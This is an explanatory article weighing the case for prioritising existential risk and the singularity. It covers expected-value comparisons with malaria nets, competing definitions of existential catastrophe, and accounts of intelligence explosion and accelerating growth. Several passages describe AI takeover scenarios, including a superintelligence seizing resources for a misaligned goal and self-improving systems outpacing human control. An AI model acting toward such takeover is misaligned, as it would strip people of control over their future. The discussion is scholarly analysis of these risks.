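# Arguments For and Against Prioritising Existential Risk and the Singularity

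## The two ideas and the question of priority

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity prematurely or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had, and existential risk is the risk of such an event. The singularity is a break in human history that would result from accelerating growth in machine intelligence. Some philosophers, futurists and AI researchers think that guarding against existential catastrophe and preparing for a singularity should come before most other causes. Their critics find both ideas too speculative to guide spending and law, dispute the calculations used to justify the priority, or worry that present harms will be neglected.

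The disagreement is easiest to see in a choice about money. A donor, or a government with an aid budget, can buy insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect sleeping children from malarial mosquitoes. *Our Top Charities*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists a cost of about $6 per net and about $5,500 per life saved, the latter an average for the money GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, a million dollars saves about 180 lives. The same million could instead fund work such as research on keeping advanced AI under control or on spotting engineered pathogens early. That work might slightly lower the chance of human extinction, but nobody can say how much it costs to avert an extinction.

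Substantial evidence supports the figure for bed nets. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100 or so. According to GiveWell's grant page, *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)*, the money buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits the grant with only the 46 million that would not have reached anyone otherwise, or nearly 700 for each death averted. GiveWell's staff also checked their earlier predictions for the country. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* reports that a national survey showed malaria infections falling by close to the amount staff had forecast, and that a Congolese firm interviewed households to confirm that past nets had arrived. Even so, the top of the middle half of GiveWell's range for the grant's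 cost-effectiveness is almost four times the bottom, so the figure for nets is "fairly well known" only to within a factor of a few.

### Expected value, credence and the far future

A donor comparing the two purchases needs a common measure. The usual one in this debate is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose programme A saves 180 lives for certain. Programme B costs the same and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 500,000 lives; otherwise it saves nobody. A's expected value is 180 lives, and B's is 0.001 × 500,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 500 lives. B has the higher expected value, even though it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving nobody.

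Work to prevent extinction resembles programme B, but with more extreme numbers. About 8 billion people are alive. If a million dollars lowers the chance that they all die by 1 in 44 million, the expected saving is 8 billion ÷ 44 million, or about 180 lives, roughly what the same money would save if spent on nets. Nets would save a hundred times as many lives as extinction work if the real reduction were 1 in 4.4 billion, but only a hundredth as many if it were 1 in 440,000. The donor could not find out by experiment which of these numbers is right.

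Much of the dispute is about what a probability is. GiveWell's estimate that malaria kills 0.88% of Congolese under-fives each year is a frequency, the number of deaths divided by the number of children. A credence is a degree of belief, which one can hold about something that has never happened. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses probability to mean roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should assign on the evidence now available. He gives the example of a cave that may house a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, entering it is a risk for someone who cannot tell, and staying out can be the rational choice.

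Estimates for bed nets also depend on judgement, but less heavily. GiveWell has to judge, for instance, whether other funders will pull back once it supplies roughly two thirds of the money for Congo's net campaigns, but its estimates start from counts. Estimates of the risk of extinction from a technology that does not yet exist depend almost entirely on judgement. One of the main disagreements between the two camps is whether credences of that kind are a good enough basis for a decision.

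The sum above counts only people now alive. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the most important one. The usual case for longtermism is that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be very many of them, and that present choices can affect how they fare or whether they exist. In his most cautious estimate, Bostrom assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, which gives 10^16 lives of normal length. If the donor's sum uses that number instead of 8 billion, extinction work ties with nets when it reduces the risk by about 1 in 55 trillion. A donor who accepts the larger number hardly needs to know how well the work performs, since almost any reduction is enough. Supporters see this as the strength of the argument, while critics see it as a sign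 that something has gone wrong.

Concern about extinction doesn't require longtermism, because the deaths of 8 billion people are reason enough to care, whatever one thinks about the far future. And a longtermist might fund a trajectory change instead of trying to prevent extinction. A trajectory change is a lasting improvement in how good the future will be if no existential catastrophe occurs.

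### Three things "priority" can mean

People who say existential risk should be a priority may be making any of three claims, and when people talk past each other in this debate, it is often because they confuse these claims.

One claim is that the next charitable dollar should go to reducing existential risk because it does more good there than anywhere else. This is a claim about the margin, so it depends on what other people have already funded. Congo had room for a $276 million grant partly because the Global Fund, historically the main funder of nets there, caps the share of its malaria money that any one country can receive. GiveWell estimated that without the grant, 16 of the 26 provinces would get no mass campaign. Professional funders routinely think in these terms. Coefficient Giving, a large funder that helped pay for the Congo grant, expects its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations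 to bring the value of GiveWell's last dollar roughly level with Coefficient's own bar for funding. The same logic applies to extinction research, where the first ten capable researchers probably achieve more than ten more added to a field of ten thousand. A claim about the next dollar can therefore be true one year and false the next, even if the danger stays the same size.

A different claim is that existential risk belongs among a government's main concerns. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, which the explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reprints. The signatories, including leading researchers, wanted the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The word "alongside" is important because a government can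 have several such concerns at once, and none of them has to do more good per dollar than bed nets. Governments also act through laws, whose drawbacks lie more in lost benefits than in money spent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a law that delays AI would lead to deaths that those cures could have prevented, and a legislator has to take those deaths into account.

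The most modest claim is that the subject deserves a larger share of research. Bostrom complained in 2012 that the risks of human extinction remained poorly understood. That is a decent argument for research, because if informed people cannot say whether the probability of a danger is one in ten or one in ten million, finding out has some value. But this uncertainty also weakens the case for donating, which requires at least a rough idea of what the money would achieve.

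An argument can therefore succeed for one of these claims and fail for the others. A philanthropist who counts all lives equally, wherever and whenever they occur, may find the appeal to 10^16 future lives persuasive. A finance minister who answers to present voters may not, but could still fund pandemic defences because a catastrophe would kill those voters. Someone who doubts every published probability can consistently want more people working on the question while giving all their spare money to fight malaria.

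### How the two ideas connect

Existential risk and the singularity have separate histories, but three links now tie them together.

The most familiar link between the two ideas is that a singularity could cause an existential catastrophe. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also outdo them at designing machines, so it would build a better one, causing an "intelligence explosion". He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the worry since then has been about that condition. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes and thought it might not be the most frightening. Amodei (2026), in *We Must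 Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process he and others call recursive self-improvement, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

A singularity could also create the vast future that makes catastrophe so bad. The figure of 10^16 lives is based on humanity staying biological and on Earth. Bostrom gives a much larger figure, 10^54 years of subjective experience, for a future in which minds run mainly on computers and spread through the accessible universe. That future would require technology far beyond anything that exists, and a singularity is the quickest proposed way to reach it. Believing in a singularity therefore raises the estimate of what extinction would destroy. Bostrom also counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never attains something close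 to the greatest technological capability possible. On his definition, a permanent ban on superintelligence (a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) might help bring about the kind of loss it was meant to prevent. A ban that ends once the technology is safe would not have this problem.

Finally, a singularity could end the period of danger. Many writers on existential risk suspect that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall very low if people get through the next few centuries. Something would have to cause that fall, and a superintelligence that watches for new plagues and keeps the peace is one candidate. Good held something close to this view. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his remark that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Axios' *Behind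 the Curtain* (2026) quotes a milder version from Amodei's January 2026 essay, which describes the present as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", implying that the turbulence will end.

These links lead to opposite conclusions about how fast to build superintelligence. Anyone who mainly fears the machines will want delay, while anyone who mainly fears nuclear war or engineered disease, and expects a well-behaved superintelligence to prevent both, has a reason to hurry. Amodei thinks that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

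One can also accept either idea and reject the other. A biologist who worries that someone will engineer a pathogen capable of killing everyone believes in existential risk but needs no opinion about self-improving machines. Someone else might expect a singularity but think it will go well, or that it will be disruptive and strange without permanently ruining anything. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence can grow fast enough for a singularity to be likely. In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Riley Harris notes that doubt about the singularity should lower concern about AI as an existential risk, but only to the extent that the concern depends on a singularity. Thorstad's argument would not reduce fears about people using AI to make weapons, for example.

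Accepting both ideas does not settle the question of priority either. Vinge thought that if a singularity was possible it would happen, even if every government in the world was in deadly fear of it, because each step in automation gave too great a competitive advantage. If that is right, money spent on prevention would be wasted, however large the stakes. But he allowed that people might still influence the conditions under which the singularity began. A case for priority needs to identify something of this sort that money, law or research could change.

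### Dates and parties

- **1965.** Good describes the intelligence explosion and judges it more probable than not that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.
- **1993.** Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presents his paper on the singularity at a symposium that NASA co-sponsors. He would be surprised, he writes, to see it before 2005 or after 2030.
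- **2002.** Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defines the term and warns that accelerating technology may be carrying humankind into a critical phase.
- **2020.** The philosopher Toby Ord publishes *The Precipice*, in which he puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about one in six.
- **July 2026.** Staff of the leading AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development.
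- **September 2026.** Amodei calls for a slower pace. In the same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence.

Academic philosophers such as Bostrom and Ord built most of the case for putting existential risk first, and they share many readers and donors with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Futurists such as Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the singularity, often with more hope than dread. AI companies warn about the technology they are building themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories of the July statement included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that they did not yet ask any company to slow down. Amodei mentions that such warnings attract accusations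 of hype, "doomerism", and trying to capture the regulators.

Others want a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. Sanders and Casar would make the prohibition permanent, and their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress but found some support for it inside the industry. One supporter, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought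 existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

The opposition is just as mixed. Thorstad disputes the arguments step by step, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun doubts that AI poses an existential risk. Scholars of AI's present harms, among them Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people already harmed by existing systems. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's renewed appeal to Congress in late 2026 was received unfavourably outside his own company.

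## What counts as an existential risk

The philosophers who developed the term "existential risk" meant something broader than the risk of human extinction, the sense in which people often use it, but they disagree about how much broader. Every definition includes an asteroid that kills everyone, but only some include a world dictatorship that lasts ten thousand years or a comfortable civilisation that stops inventing things. Anyone who wants to prioritise existential risk needs to know which of these disasters the term covers, because people agree much more readily about some than others.

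### Bostrom's grid and Ord's potential

Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic ...". He classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person through a locality, the whole world and several generations to what he calls pan-generational, meaning all or almost all future generations. Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A crushing harm kills people or drastically and permanently lowers their quality of life. A broken leg is personal and endurable. The loss of a minor folk song is pan-generational, since nobody will ever hear it again, but imperceptible. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing. The world wars and the Spanish flu fall short of this, and hardly show on a graph of world population. Probability would be a third dimension, so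 a very unlikely risk can still be existential.

Bostrom then sorts existential risks into four classes based on how they relate to technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An engineered disease kills everyone |
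| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilisation collapses after a nuclear war and never recovers, or a stable world regime blocks all further technology |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put it right | Machines without consciousness replace people, leaving a rich civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it |
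| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | Hostile extraterrestrials destroy a flourishing civilisation |

He includes subsequent ruination mostly for completeness, because people today can influence it only by helping humanity reach maturity in good condition. He would consider humanity's end a success rather than a catastrophe if it came when the universe ran out of usable energy, after humanity had achieved a reasonably large part of its potential.

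Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. Unlike Bostrom's definition, Ord's does not mention technological maturity, but it still covers many of the same cases. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his view that locking in the present state of civilisation would be a catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the parents may have ruined the adult's life. Ord would therefore count a permanent halt to technology as an existential catastrophe only if the futures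 it rules out would have been much better than the present, whereas for Bostrom it is one by definition.

### Greaves's search for a better definition

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers several candidate definitions and looks for counterexamples to each.

The simplest definition of an existential risk is a risk of human extinction, but this is too broad. Every species ends eventually, so only an early end can be a catastrophe. The definition also includes cases where *Homo sapiens* slowly evolves into another species, or gives way to beings of its own design that are just as intelligent and just as capable of happiness. The human species would be gone, but this need not be terrible from an impartial standpoint.

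Greaves therefore tries "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" as a definition. Under this wording, our descendants on other planets would count as survivors, but an unrelated alien civilisation would not. She thinks this is about the best definition based on extinction, but it still omits disasters that worry researchers at least as much, such as a nuclear war that leaves a few survivors scraping a living for the rest of the species' existence. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that rules the world for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime had ruined nearly everything long before.

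The next candidate definition is based on value rather than survival. It defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves takes the total value to be what immediate, painless extinction would destroy. A permanent dictatorship now qualifies. But if rebels overthrow a dictatorship after ten years, it was never an existential catastrophe, so people living under one cannot be certain whether an existential catastrophe has happened. The definition can also include trivial acts. Helping a stranger across the road changes the timing of the stranger's day, and so perhaps which children are later born. If a descendant of those children set up a permanent tyranny a century later, helping the stranger would have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this result "arguably a little strange" but tolerable, because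 nobody could have foreseen the tyranny and refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster. Requiring the harm to be part of the event itself, as the drownings were part of the 2004 tsunami, would exclude helping the stranger. But it would also exclude extinction, since on this view most of the loss is the value of the future that would have followed.

Judging an event by its prospects at the time deals with both problems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value. They were thinking of a dictatorship from which humanity has a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, and before the outcome is known, nobody can say whether the loss is permanent. With expected value, the answer does not have to wait. Greaves writes the condition as an inequality, which in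 slightly simplified notation is

E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

where V is value, C is the event in question, X is immediate painless extinction, and α is whatever counts as a large fraction. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 and extinction a value of 0. A dictatorship takes over, life under it is worth 5, and there is a 1% chance of an escape that restores the full 100. The expected value falls to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The takeover has destroyed 94% of the value, which is a catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%.

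This version fails in a subtler case, which Greaves calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over, and people reasonably believe they have an 80% chance of overthrowing it. Only the regime's inner circle knows that its technology makes it unbeatable. Using the same numbers, the people put the expected value of their future at 81. Then the secret leaks and the figure drops to 5. Under the inequality, the leak counts as an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed one that had already happened. Greaves's remedy is to base the probabilities on what the leak would cause, rather than on what one would believe after learning that it had occurred, an operation philosophers call counterfactual imaging. The leak would not cause the regime to be permanent, so the expected value stays at 81. She also requires the loss to be permanent, to exclude a fanciful case in which a sadist creates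 and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal.

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions refer to the loss of humanity's potential. If potential means the best future still possible, a dictatorship that humanity has a 1% chance of escaping destroys none of it, since that future could still happen. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definitions leave out catastrophes that consist of humanity acting badly, including most dictatorships. Greaves thinks the definitions work only if potential means expected value, in which case the word "potential" adds nothing. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value, with the probabilities based on the evidence.

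A drawback of her definition is that an event can be an existential catastrophe even if everything later turns out well. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this and call the lucky escape an "existential eucatastrophe", a sudden large gain in expected value that offsets the earlier loss.

### "Drastic", "humanity" and "potential"

Even with a more careful definition, the concept still faces the complaint that it is too vague to use. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) make this complaint from within the field in *Democratising Risk*. When they released a first version in 2021, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom wrote his paper. They ask how severe the destruction has to be, how likely it must be to last, and how probable a disaster must be before it counts as a risk worth listing. If these questions are left open, two analysts with the same evidence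 can classify the same danger differently without either being mistaken.

Ord deliberately leaves the severity threshold vague, requiring only that very little of our potential remains. Greaves suggests that the threshold α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. If the chance of escape from the dictatorship above were 30% instead of 1%, the takeover would destroy about two thirds of the expected value. It would then count as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but as a trajectory change at the 90% threshold.

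How often such cases arise depends on what futures are likely. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that it would make sense to focus only on existential risk if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless. Almost any threshold would then classify those futures the same way. They think futures in between are likely too. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of their paper, supports this by describing how values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed this century in better or worse forms. A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* replied that most such outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the achievable value, and would therefore be existential catastrophes anyway. The disagreement is partly about what the future will be like and partly about how much value must be lost for an outcome to count as an existential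 catastrophe.

Writers on existential risk also disagree about what "humanity" means, which no choice of percentage would settle. Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and thinks that permanently ruling out a radical change in human nature might be an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord saying that he does not mean to exclude animals or our successors. Cremer and Kemp would rather study the risk to *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask living people what future they want. Someone who shares their focus could regard the complete replacement of humans by enhanced beings as extinction, while for Bostrom, preventing that replacement forever could be the catastrophe.

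Another question is whose values determine our potential. Bostrom admits that while extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on a value judgement. One of Ord's examples of a dystopia that people might choose for themselves is a world permanently committed to a single fundamentalist religion, which its believers would call salvation. Ord's answer is that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp consider this circular, because one cannot tell whether our potential is safe without already knowing what it consists of. They accept that some events, such as an asteroid strike, would remove nearly every future that anyone might value. For other risks, making the world safe involves choosing between values before the Long Reflection can guide those choices.

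### A contested utopia

Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge is that the standard definition assumes a particular view of a good future. They call this view the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs: transhumanism, the view that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human; total utilitarianism, the view that a world is better the more total well-being it contains, so adding happy people improves it; and strong longtermism. They doubt that many people hold all three, and cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians.

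The best example from critics of Bostrom's classification is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly on Earth for another billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's classification counts this as permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same category as dying out in a nuclear war next year, though few people would think the two comparable.

In partial defence, Bostrom says it is not true by definition that existential catastrophes are bad, and that one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. But this defence weakens the case for prioritising existential risk. If a plateau counts as an existential catastrophe whether or not it is bad, the label alone is no reason to prevent it. The reason has to come from the further claim that mature technology would make the future enormously better, which Cremer and Kemp dispute.

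The charge has less force against Greaves's definition, which leaves "value" open. Someone who cares most about equality and a healthy planet could rate the billion-year plateau close to the best future available, and so not consider it a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp expect that in practice writers will still interpret value in terms of the same utopia. They point out that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells on expansion into space, and that Ord treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a loss of potential without explaining why. They even see an advantage in Bostrom's bluntness, since readers can tell what they are rejecting. This is a fair criticism of how people apply the definition, but it doesn't show that the definition requires the utopia.

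Policy can depend on the difference. Someone whose ideal future requires overcoming human biology would see slowing technology as a risk, while others see the risk in speeding it up. Cremer and Kemp recommend that researchers estimate the chances of extinction and of global catastrophe separately from the debate over which futures are worth having.

### Whether slow erosion counts

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources to achieve a badly chosen goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

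Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated images and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that no government can stop. None of the earlier harms would have threatened civilisation by itself.

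Kasirzadeh presents Ord as a defender of the decisive picture because Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But Ord's definition also covers slow processes such as climate change, provided there is a point after which recovery is no longer possible. He dates the catastrophe to that point, even if the worst effects come centuries later.

An existential catastrophe may not happen at any single moment. Twenty shocks could each remove a tenth of the remaining expected value, leaving only 12% at the end. The total loss would be comparable to that from a permanent dictatorship, but no single shock would come near even the 50% threshold, so a definition that requires one event would not cover this case. Greaves considers a version that avoids the problem, though she offers it for other reasons. On this version, a catastrophe occurred between two dates if expected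 value, given the objective chances at each date, fell by a large enough fraction. The twenty shocks would qualify over a long enough interval. She leans against this version because it requires specifying which objective chances are relevant, and the chances a political scientist would recognise differ from those in physics.

Whether a gradual collapse could be existential is a separate, factual question. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why survivors would fail to rebuild over the following thousand years. Bostrom thinks any scenario of permanent collapse needs such an explanation, and he offers a few candidates, including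 the destruction of a resource essential to recovery and the discovery of an easy means of mass destruction that nobody can erase from human knowledge. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario includes something like the second, because private laboratories with little expertise use AI to engineer deadlier pathogens. But the collapse begins with the cyberattack, and she does not use the pathogens to explain why survivors could never rebuild. The scenario is a plausible route to a global catastrophe, but it does not yet fully explain why that catastrophe would be existential.

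### Whether extinction is a clear enough core

The natural reply to these complaints is that a concept can be useful despite borderline cases. Bostrom compares existential risk with democracy. A black hole is clearly not a democracy, and people still use the word even though some countries are hard to classify without taking a political stand. Similarly, everyone can agree that human extinction counts as an existential risk, whatever they think of plateaus. Cremer and Kemp more or less concede this when they say that most people would probably want to avoid extinction.

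The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted by Pielke in *Global Existential Risks*, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Under this definition, a permanent world dictatorship is not an existential risk. The Act uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that would seriously harm civilisation or set it back worldwide. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in their assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a much wider definition of existential risk, but they still advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction.

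The reply works well for asteroids and plagues but less well for AI. If machines replaced people entirely, that would be extinction in biological terms. By Bostrom's definition, intelligent life from Earth would have survived, so the outcome would be a flawed realisation if the machines lacked consciousness, and possibly no catastrophe if they lived well. By the narrower of Greaves's extinction definitions, whether this is extinction depends on whether the machines are sentient, which is hard to establish. The comparison with democracy also addresses only part of the complaint. People could know every fact about a fair, stable, low-technology world and still disagree over whether it is a disaster, so their disagreement is not uncertainty about a borderline.

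So the vagueness matters more for some arguments than for others. The case based on people now alive needs only the core risk of extinction, and in some ways less. It applies to anything that would kill billions, whether or not survivors could rebuild, and to a takeover in which machines kill everyone, whether or not the machines are conscious. The case based on the enormous number of people who could live in future can also rest on extinction alone, but it assumes that the future would be good on balance. Greaves notes that some philosophers reject this assumption, for instance because they give preventing suffering much more weight than happiness, or because of what humans do to animals.

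Other arguments depend on the wider notion of existential risk. Anyone who fears a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship as much as extinction, even if it kills nobody, needs a standard for comparing the two. So does anyone who opposes a lasting ban on superintelligence because they think it would sacrifice most of humanity's potential, or who follows maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They all have to defend a view about what makes a future valuable, and they cannot rely on the near-universal agreement that extinction would be bad.

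Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century covers extinction, but also collapses with survivors and dystopias in which nobody dies early. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report it as a chance of extinction. Multiplying it by 8 billion people gives an expected toll of about 1.3 billion deaths, but this wrongly assumes that every such catastrophe would kill everyone.

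## What counts as a singularity

"Singularity" is an even looser term than "existential risk". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. One is the moment when technological change begins to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. He thought the main meanings fall into three groups: an explosion of machine intelligence, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future, and accelerating change across technology as a whole. People usually associate these with Good, Vinge and Kurzweil respectively. The differences matter for prioritisation because evidence for one kind of singularity may not be evidence for another.

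### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since it would also be better than people at designing machines, he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out a step that Good left implicit. If people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it designs machines better than people do, it can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. The argument sets no timetable, so each generation might take a week or thirty years.

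Vinge focused more on whether the future could still be predicted. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled John von Neumann speaking of history approaching "some essential singularity" as progress sped up, but Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered the arrival of minds greater than human ones essential to the singularity. Without them, he expected fast progress to produce more technical riches than people could ever properly absorb. He thought such minds could arise through several routes, including computers, networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. Any of these would lead to a point "where our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future.

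The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), gives the usual argument that we can't predict what happens beyond the singularity. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play at Deep Blue's level, so to know what a superhuman mind will do, you would need to be at least as clever. This proves less than it seems to, because a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still safely predict that it will win.

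Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is fast and deep enough to transform human life irreversibly. His evidence is a large collection of trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), for example, he plots the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers, which doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He insists that growth rates will stay finite. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he says the change will seem to rupture history only to people who have not enhanced their brains. He also rejects Vinge's wall, because he thinks people can reason abstractly well enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

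Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, whereas Good and most of those who worry about extinction imagine machines that surpass people. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) treats these as two very different scenarios, one in which enhanced humans become a posthuman race and another in which software minds improve themselves.

Yudkowsky noticed that the modest versions of the three ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical trend in chip speeds to predict the computers of 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human machines won't push progress above the old trend, which contradicts the strong form of Good's idea. They also assume that the world after such machines is predictable, which contradicts Vinge.

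Each idea of the singularity needs its own evidence. Kurzweil's 49 machines are evidence that people made computing cheaper for most of a century, but not that a computer can design a better computer. If an AI company proved that each of its models had built an improved successor without human help, that would strongly support Good's idea, but it would be little evidence about whether housing, energy or medicine was improving exponentially. A brain implant that produced superhuman thinkers might bring about Vinge's horizon even if no machine ever improved itself.

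### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

Eden and colleagues identified a form that the various singularity hypotheses share, and Thorstad adopts it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. For Good the quantity is machine intelligence, and for Kurzweil it is the power of technology generally. Vinge mainly emphasises the discontinuity, and for him a single jump to superhuman intelligence would almost be enough to count as a singularity.

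The singularity that Thorstad argues against is close to what people in the debate over existential risk usually mean by the term. Artificial agents improve their own general intelligence until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them. Thorstad quotes two advocates, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, or 2 to 3 orders of magnitude above it.

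"Accelerating" is ambiguous because a growth rate can be relative or absolute. Going from 1 to 2 is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, but the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth, like compound interest, has a constant relative rate, so it accelerates only in the absolute sense. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both senses and reaches infinity on a definite date.

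An equation in Sandberg's survey covers most of these cases:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the quantity, X′ is how fast it grows, g is a constant, and φ reflects how much the existing stock of X helps to produce more. If φ is 0, the stock doesn't help and growth is linear. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X goes to infinity in a finite time. Logistic growth follows a different equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, where r is a constant and K is a ceiling. It looks exponential at first and flattens as X approaches K.

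In the following examples, each quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2, or very nearly, after two years.

| Growth | Rule | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 0.5 a year | 6 | 11 | 16 | About 2,000 years |
| Exponential | Doubles every two years | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 | About 20 years |
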